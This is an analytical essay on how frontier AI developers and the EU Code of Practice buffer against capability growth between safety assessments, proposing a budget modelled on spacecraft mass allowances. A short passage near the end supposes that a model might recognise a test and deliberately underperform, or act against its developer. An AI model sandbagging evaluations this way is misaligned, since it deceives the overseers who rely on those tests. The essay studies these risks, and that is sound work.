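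Because the maximum gap between Risk Reports is fixed, capability can change more between reports when progress is faster. At METR's long-run doubling time of 197 days, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.9 in six months. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026, they would grow by a factor of 3.2.

One of the new thresholds depends partly on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate is uncertain and may use a different baseline, so it does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has no alert threshold below this one, although its policy says that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds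 might be sensible.

Anthropic also changed what it would do at a threshold. In 2023 it committed to pausing whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise it may pause but does not promise to. Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer stops while less careful ones continue.

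In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow. It also warns that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for it.

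### Google's alert thresholds

Google describes its buffer more directly than Anthropic now does. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Below each one, Google sets an alert threshold to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold therefore depends on estimates of how fast the model's abilities will grow and how long Google will wait before assessing it again.

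Google does not publish either estimate or the size of the resulting buffer. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2026 version has no fixed interval, and Google instead carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outside users. For later versions, it checks general benchmarks and other information after a post-training run, and repeats the full assessment if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety.

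The buffer can grow or shrink. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or lower the alert threshold. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google decides that it is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the company may update the threshold. That makes sense if the original was set too low to give a useful warning. But outsiders see neither the old value nor the new one, so they cannot tell whether a change corrects the threshold or weakens it.

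Google also tries to include some future growth in the test itself by giving models suitable scaffolds and enough computation to show what people are likely to build with them. It usually allows for the possibility that others will elicit stronger capabilities from a model than its own tests did. It makes an exception for automated AI research because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that work than it does. It may therefore use its own experience of how much AI speeds up research as evidence.

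In the 2026 version, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant but less severe risks and call for lighter safeguards. A model that helps someone carry out a smaller chemical or biological attack could reach one of these levels before it reaches a critical level. The tracked levels may give an early warning, but Google sets them by how much harm a model could do, not how fast it might improve.

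### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses capability growth mainly by treating test results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation methods keep improving. It does this even though OpenAI tests models with the best scaffolds available, the most capable settings and very few refusals. OpenAI promises to take this uncertainty into account but gives no formula or number for doing so.

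OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A high score can lead to a deeper investigation, such as work with human experts or a laboratory study. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, then weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's framework does not require a fixed distance between the indicative score and the capability threshold.

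The first version of the framework, in December 2023, called for testing whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version has no such trigger, and OpenAI now assesses any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards. This can include an old model if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it, releases its weights or adds major features. The rule works well for growth from a known change by OpenAI, but less well for growth from a new scaffold that someone else invents. For that, OpenAI says it monitors new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed.

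OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and for AI research it uses the lower one partly to gain time. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is for AI to cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months. OpenAI wants to have made much of its investment in security and safety research by the time a model reaches High, because it may not have time later.

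*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, says the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. Readers have to look for them in the reports OpenAI publishes with each model. This makes the buffer hard to judge, because a difficult test with a low passing score and an easy test with a high one could give very different amounts of warning.

### The EU's safety margin

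The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires a margin more explicitly. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk and must add a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible capability improvements after the assessment, errors such as under-elicitation, and the chance that safeguards will fail.

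The Code lets the developer choose the size of the margin and requires only that it be appropriate. It suggests that developers consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk level. They generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares a dozen companies' policies. One of the companies, the South Korean internet company Naver, planned to test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Such figures set how often a developer tests, not how far below the danger level it stays. Among the policies in the next table, only Anthropic's from 2023 gives a number for that distance.

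| Policy | Published size of buffer | When assessment or reporting is due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 6 times effective compute | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | None | When effective compute more than doubles |
| Google, 2024 | None | Every sixfold rise and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | None | Fourfold rise or 6 months of enhancements |
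| OpenAI, 2025 | None | Before a deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold |
| EU Code, 2025 | None | Reports on top models updated at least every 6 months, with exceptions |
| Google, 2026 | None | Before first external release, then after important improvements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None | Every 3 to 6 months, and when a model is significantly more capable |

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

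Anthropic first activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a weapon but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

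In this case, uncertainty served as the buffer. Anthropic acted when it no longer had enough evidence that the model was safe, which could be well before the model became dangerous. The policy warned that Anthropic might have to apply the safeguards for a substantial period to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold. The size of such a buffer depends on the quality of the tests. A developer with weak tests will act early if it takes their limits seriously, but may act late if it trusts them too much.

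Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. This is plausible for biological weapons, but the timing shows that a developer can change what a threshold requires just as a model approaches it.

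Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Because it took the precaution without being able to show that its models had passed the threshold, its case to them was weak.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

Automated research was harder to judge. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. It also set a lower checkpoint for models that could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model below the checkpoint could not have reached the threshold, so the checkpoint worked much like an alert threshold.

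The checkpoint seems to have given little warning. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 5 hours, in the middle of the checkpoint's range, but Anthropic was already finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that the model had reached the full threshold. This comparison is approximate because METR and Anthropic used different tasks.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its next model, Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold either. It admitted that such decisions had become more subjective than it wanted, so it did not rely on them alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis of the risks from a model pursuing its own goals, so Anthropic did much of that work early, without having to settle whether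 Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision about hacking in August 2026. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. Within days of getting new test results for Astra, which it had not yet released, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

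According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it continued developing the model under the new controls.

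Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released it the same day with stronger protections. Before the launch, OpenAI had said it would initially limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, then expand access for defensive use.

The precaution gave OpenAI some time to prepare before the release. It gave less protection during development, because the warning came when staff were already using the model. To give the warning before then, a buffer would have to trigger on an earlier checkpoint or on a forecast made before training.

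### A buffer measured in time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a different kind of buffer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also called for outside testing and for government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

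The wait would give people time to discover what a model can do before it influences its successor, and nobody would have to estimate how far the model is from a dangerous level. Two to three months is longer than OpenAI took between its warning about Astra and the release, and longer than the 30 days within which Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report. It may still be too short for laboratory studies of biological risk, which have taken so long that newer models came out before the studies finished.

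Time is easier to verify than capability, but a fixed wait, like a fixed testing interval, doesn't adjust to the pace of progress. In 60 to 90 days, time horizons grow by 24 to 37 percent at METR's long-run doubling time, and by 46 to 77 percent at the rate reported in November 2026. The law would also need to define a "much stronger" model, so someone would still have to measure capability to decide when the wait applies.

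## Could capability growth be budgeted like mass?

A developer could budget capability growth much as engineers budget mass, and AI safety proposals already contain most of the parts. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are so uncertain that a plausible change to any one of them can decide whether a model passes. The practices around mass budgets, such as itemised allowances and a required response to a shortfall, would probably transfer better than the numbers.

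### Earlier proposals

METR (2024) came closest to the idea in an example protocol for testing whether an AI model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. The protocol scores the model in hours of human work, adjusts the score for further training or better elicitation, and compares the result with thresholds that determine the safeguards. A developer planning to scale the model up would allow for the extra effective compute, and one planning to release the weights would allow for the fine-tuning that other people might do.

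METR did not recommend general figures for the adjustment or the thresholds, but it offered one very cautious rule. Under that rule, a model that scored below 1 hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophic harm, even after a further fourfold scale-up. Leading models now score far above 1 hour, so the rule no longer applies to them.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, recommends showing a "margin of safety" on a continuous scale of difficulty. If a model can manage only an easy version of a cyberattack, the guide counts the gap between that version and a real attack as the margin. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) proposes a similar margin and likens it to the safety factors in physical structures. Those factors, which can be 4 or more for critical fasteners, are not the same as growth allowances.

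*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) explicitly borrows from aerospace and defines a "Trust Margin" for AI agents, but this margin measures an agent's reliability, not how much more capable it might become. None of these works compares capability growth with mass growth, so the comparison below appears to be new, although its steps are close to METR's.

### Matching the terms

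| Mass budget | Capability budget | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mass | Assessed capability | 20 hours |
| Mass growth allowance | Correction for under-elicitation, and expected growth before the next assessment | × 1.5 and × 2.83 |
| Predicted mass | Predicted capability | 85 hours |
| Required mass margin | Extra room for surprises | × 1.25 |
| Allowable mass | Capability threshold | 100 hours |

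The safety buffer corresponds to the allowance and margin together.

Under-elicitation does not fit the scheme well, because an engineer who found a measurement error in a mass estimate would correct the basic mass directly. But listing under-elicitation on a separate line lets a reviewer see how large the correction is and question it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once its 50 percent time horizon reaches 100 hours. An assessment today puts the horizon at 20 hours, and the next one is due in six months. All the figures are invented.

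1. The developer thinks better elicitation could raise the result by half: 20 × 1.5 = 30 hours.
2. It expects the horizon to double every four months. Six months is one and a half doublings, or a factor of 2.83: 30 × 2.83 = 85 hours.
3. It requires a further 25 percent for surprises: 85 × 1.25 = 106 hours.

The total is over 100 hours, so the developer has to act now, even though the model has scored only a fifth of the threshold. The developer could strengthen the safeguards or bring the next assessment forward. Reassessing after four months would reduce the growth factor to 2 and the total to 75 hours. The total would stay within 100 hours if the interval were no longer than just under 5.7 months.

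| Months until next assessment | Growth factor | Total for a model assessed at 20 hours | Highest assessed level that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38 hours | 53 hours |
| 2 | 1.41 | 53 hours | 38 hours |
| 4 | 2 | 75 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 | 2.83 | 106 hours | 19 hours |

The last column is in effect an alert threshold. Google publishes no such calculation for its own.

The three growth factors multiply rather than add. The difference is small in a mass budget, where a 15 percent allowance and a 15 percent margin come to 30 percent if engineers add them and 32 percent if they multiply them. In the capability budget, adding the three increases (50, 183 and 25 percent) would give 72 hours, and the model would wrongly pass.

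Multiplying can also count the same gain twice. If a better scaffold explains both the under-elicitation and part of the later growth, the true total is lower than the product. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast enhancements like scaffolds improve. They concluded that there was too little data and that experiments should prioritize testing how well different enhancements combine.

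### How large should the elicitation factor be?

METR (2024) ran a companion study to its protocol to help estimate the size of this correction. On 195 fairly easy tasks, OpenAI's fine-tuning had raised GPT-4's success rate from 5 to about 30 percent. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the rate to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

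The time-horizon formula allows a rough conversion. If all the tasks were equally difficult and *b* were 1, METR's improvements would have multiplied the horizon by about 1.4, close to the 1.5 in the example, and OpenAI's fine-tuning would have multiplied it by about 8. A model that its developer has already fine-tuned well may therefore need a modest correction, while an early checkpoint could need a much larger one.

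Even a finished model can have a large gap between its measured and achievable performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of memory flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt. When AISI allowed more tokens, the horizon on short cyber tasks grew about sevenfold. A sevenfold gap would put the invented model's horizon at 140 hours before any growth.

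Elicitation also has no natural end point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but notes that there is always some way to improve a model's performance further. It suggests that always exceeding the attacker's effort is probably too conservative, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

### Fixed weights grow more slowly

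The doubling time in the example comes from successive models, each newly trained. A deployed model can improve only through post-training enhancements, so applying that doubling time to it overstates its growth.

Anthropic's informal 2024 estimate attributed a factor of 3 a year to post-training enhancements, out of 35-fold growth in effective compute, or about 31 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons rise in step with effective compute, post-training enhancements alone would multiply the deployed model's horizon by about 1.4 in six months, rather than 2.83. The total would then be 52 hours instead of 106, and the model would pass easily.

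A developer therefore needs two budgets, with a smaller growth factor for a model already in use and a larger one for the next model in training. A single budget would either restrict the deployed model too early or let a new checkpoint pass under an allowance meant for an old one.

### An allowance that rises and resets

A satellite's mass allowance shrinks because engineers learn more about each part until they can weigh it. For a deployed AI model, uncertainty about its capabilities grows after each assessment, because people keep finding new ways to use the model. Its growth allowance would start near zero on the day of an assessment, rise until the next one, and then reset.

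Barnett and Thiergart describe a similar pattern for models still in training. Each evaluation gives some assurance about the next stretch of scaling, but that assurance weakens as scaling continues, so the developer has to evaluate again before it runs out.

The range of possible growth also widens with the time between assessments. Based on METR's longest and shortest recent estimates of the doubling time, successor models would improve by a factor of 1.11 to 1.21 in one month and 1.9 to 3.2 in six. A mistake about the pace of progress therefore matters little if the next assessment is a month away.

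Suppose the developer in the example reassesses after four months and finds a horizon of 26 hours. The horizon has grown by 30 percent, while the budget allowed for a doubling, so the growth factor was too high for this model. The growth allowance resets to zero, but the starting point is now higher. At the same assumed doubling time, the longest interval that passes therefore falls from almost 5.7 months to about 4.1.

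The interval between assessments shrinks as the model approaches the threshold. Once the assessed level reaches 53 hours, no interval is short enough, because the elicitation factor and the margin take up all the room left below the threshold. Frequent assessment can postpone the need for stronger safeguards, but not indefinitely if the model keeps improving.

### Capability has no kilogram

A kilogram is the same on every project, and engineers can check a predicted mass by weighing the finished satellite. METR acknowledged in its protocol that the time a human needs for a task is "not a great metric" of how difficult the task is for a model, or of how dangerous the ability is. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than 8 hours, and METR had estimated the times for the rest.

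Whether a model passes can depend on how assessors count human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. In the example, that would raise the four-month total from 75 hours to between 96 and 110, and the model could pass or fail depending on where in that range it fell.

A budget can work without a physical unit, though, if a given ratio means roughly the same thing anywhere on the scale. The unevenness that Fithian found is mostly in tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so multiplying horizons is easier to defend for today's models than it was for models that could manage only a few minutes' work. However, there is little data near 100 hours.

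Better tests also reduce the uncertainty. METR's enlarged task set cut the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, though that still far exceeds a margin of 1.25. This improvement may not continue. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, whereas a spacecraft's mass gets easier to measure as launch approaches.

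The lack of a final weighing is a more serious problem. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can show what a model can do but can never establish the most it could do. This is more manageable for misuse, because the assessor only needs to get more out of the model than an attacker could, and it has advantages such as access to versions without safety training.

That answer fails if the model itself is the danger. It might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, or use abilities that no human knows how to bring out. An elicitation factor based on past tests would not cover either case. A capability budget therefore suits the risk of people misusing a model better than the risk of a model acting against its developer.

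### The limit is a judgement

A rocket that is too heavy will not reach orbit, whatever its managers decide. Passing an AI capability threshold has no such definite consequence, and companies set their thresholds differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI defines its High threshold for hacking by what a model can do, while Google defines its threshold by how much harm the model would add. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google's.

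Spacecraft mass limits differ from AI capability thresholds, but less than they seem to. Managers often choose a spacecraft's allowable mass, and NASA raised the Lunar Module's limit several times. But NASA had to find the capacity elsewhere, whereas a developer can raise a capability threshold by editing a document.

A developer can tie the threshold to something outside its control by working backwards from harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests deciding how much risk is acceptable and using that to help set capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues turn this into a calculation. For each kind of attack, the expected yearly harm is:

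harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, add up the results for each kind of attack, and multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can copy and modify.

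Suppose society will accept $100 million a year in added harm, and a model would add $60 million through public access. If open weights doubled the exposure, the harm would rise to $120 million and exceed the limit. The capability threshold would therefore depend on how the model is released, much as a rocket's mass limit depends on the orbit.

But the method cannot yet produce a reliable number. Anterola and colleagues call their values for hacking illustrative, and found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure. Google also considers what other publicly available models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. This makes sense for judging added harm, but one company's release can then loosen the limit for the next.

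### Developers want the growth

Nobody on a spacecraft project wants extra mass for its own sake, and a control board looks for ways to remove it. But AI developers spend billions of dollars to make their models more capable, so an allowance for capability growth would look more like a target than a reserve for unwelcome growth.

Flight software is a closer comparison to AI capability than mass is, because users of both keep asking for more functions. NASA still keeps processor time free for new functions, partly because the engineers who want to use a resource do not control its limit. An AI developer that sets its own threshold, runs the tests and earns money from the model has no such separation unless it creates one.

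This conflict can distort the assessment as well as the threshold. Spacecraft teams in a competition tend to submit low first estimates, and an AI developer has a similar reason to prefer a low score when its model is close to a threshold with burdensome consequences. METR recommended pausing to build better tests when a model first causes concern, but also warned that developers would have many chances to design new tests that give the result they want.

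The budget limits how capable a model may become under its present safeguards, so a developer can still build a more capable model if it adds safeguards first. This works only if someone checks that the new safeguards are good enough.

### Growth may come in jumps

A multiplying factor assumes fairly steady growth. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that a developer relying on early warnings assumes, among other things, a large enough gap in training computation between the warning signs and the dangerous ability. They argue that nobody can robustly justify this assumption, because no method can predict the size of the gap or even whether one exists.

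The gap could fail if it is smaller than the developer expected and the model crosses it between assessments. It could also fail if the warning signs and the dangerous ability appear together because both depend on the same underlying improvement.

A larger margin can help with the first problem. If the invented model's ability unexpectedly doubled on top of its expected growth, the four-month prediction would rise from 60 to 120 hours. To allow for this, the developer would need a margin of 2 instead of 1.25, which would lower the highest assessed level that passed from 27 hours to 17. The developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards earlier on every model, including the many that would never jump.

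No margin solves the second problem, because the developer has nothing to measure until the model already has the dangerous ability. Spacecraft have few comparable surprises. The data-handling equipment on one of the ten NASA missions doubled in mass, but a larger radio or computer does not double the mass of the rest of the spacecraft. An advance in training, by contrast, can improve many of a model's abilities at once.

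### Growth outside the developer's control

A developer can reassess and withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. *Safety Cases* points out that this depends on keeping the weights secure. Once the weights are public or stolen, anyone who has them can fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer act on a new assessment.

A six-month allowance makes no sense for such a model, because the developer would have to budget for the whole time it stays in use. At the slower growth rate for fixed weights, the invented model's total would reach 100 hours after about 18 months, and people often use open models for longer than that. Growth might slow before then, since a fixed set of weights probably has a ceiling, but nobody has measured it.

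The budget is still useful as a test before release. A developer could estimate whether the model would stay below the threshold after several years of other people's improvements, and keep the weights private if not. The estimate would be poor, but the developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them.

### Which practices could transfer

Spacecraft engineers set an allowance for each item according to how well they know it. AI developers could do the same for each type of change.

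| Change | Who can make it | When its allowance can shrink |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per answer | Users and the developer | After tests with the largest budget that users could afford |
| Better tools or scaffolds | Users and the developer | After tests with the best versions available |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, some customers, and anyone with the weights | After assessors have fine-tuned the model on the dangerous task |
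| Further training | The developer | After tests of the newest checkpoint |
| A technique that nobody has found | Anyone | Never, so it belongs in the margin |

This gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because each good test lets them hold a smaller allowance. It also resembles NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's "test as you fly" rule, under which projects should test hardware in a configuration as close as possible to the one used in space. A model tested without the tools its users have would not meet that standard.

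Just as Goddard holds its margin at mission level, an AI company could let someone outside the model's development team control the margin. The team could reduce its allowances by producing evidence, but could not use up the margin just to meet a release date.

Publishing definitions would take little effort. A reader needs to know whether a horizon is for 50 or 80 percent reliability, how many tokens the model had, and where the growth rate came from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that graded companies' policies, gave Google's policy 25 percent for explaining how it allows for post-training enhancements. It asked for details such as which enhancements the tests included and what forecasts supported the buffer. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to go further and require developers to publish and justify all their main assumptions, with outside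 experts checking them.

A growth database would take longer to build. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators have no track record of forecasting capabilities, and that there may be too few generations of models to establish one before models become dangerous. Retesting old models whenever someone invents a better scaffold would help with part of this problem. Each retest would add a data point on how much capability grows when the weights stay fixed, without waiting for the next generation.

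The EU's AI Office could collect some of the records. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice requires developers to give the office details of their safety margins and of the conditions under which their case for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. Developers may express their estimates of when a model will pass the next level of risk as probability distributions, which the office could later compare with what happened.

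The last practice is to require action when the predicted value exceeds the allocation. At Goddard, engineers must then tell the project and start fixing the problem, even if the current value is still below the allocation. Under a similar rule in the EU Code, a developer that can reasonably foresee that a model's risk will soon be unacceptable must take measures to keep the risk acceptable before it proceeds. A model with a 20-hour score and a 106-hour total could trigger that rule, depending on how much weight the developer gives its forecast.

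### Alternatives to a growth budget

The simplest alternative is to test often. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the EU Code, suggests brief checks at every doubling of effective compute, after each stage of post-training, and before a model gets new tools or a wider group of users. This would remove most of the need to forecast growth, but the elicitation factor and the margin would still be necessary, and brief checks are more likely than full ones to miss an ability. Anthropic gave up testing every three months partly because the schedule left too little time for thorough work.

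Another approach is to commit in advance. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy research institute, describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and must delay the model if necessary. These commitments define what to do at the threshold but not how early to start preparing. That timing matters in METR's template, which requires strong security for model weights before the developer trains a model that can complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. To meet that requirement, the developer must forecast what the next model will be able to do, but the template leaves the dates blank.

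A developer could also apply safeguards well before a model reaches any threshold, without calculating how close it is. Google says it does this where appropriate. Early safeguards protect against sudden jumps in capability and bad tests better than a budget does. They also have drawbacks, such as making models refuse legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers, and these last longer the earlier the safeguards begin. A growth budget could help a developer decide when the safeguards are worth these drawbacks.

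For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of progress instead of a level of ability. A developer or regulator would choose a measure of AI progress, establish the usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. This avoids deciding how many hours of research ability are dangerous. But the threshold would be crossed only after acceleration had begun, and the same acceleration would make every growth factor in a capability budget too small.
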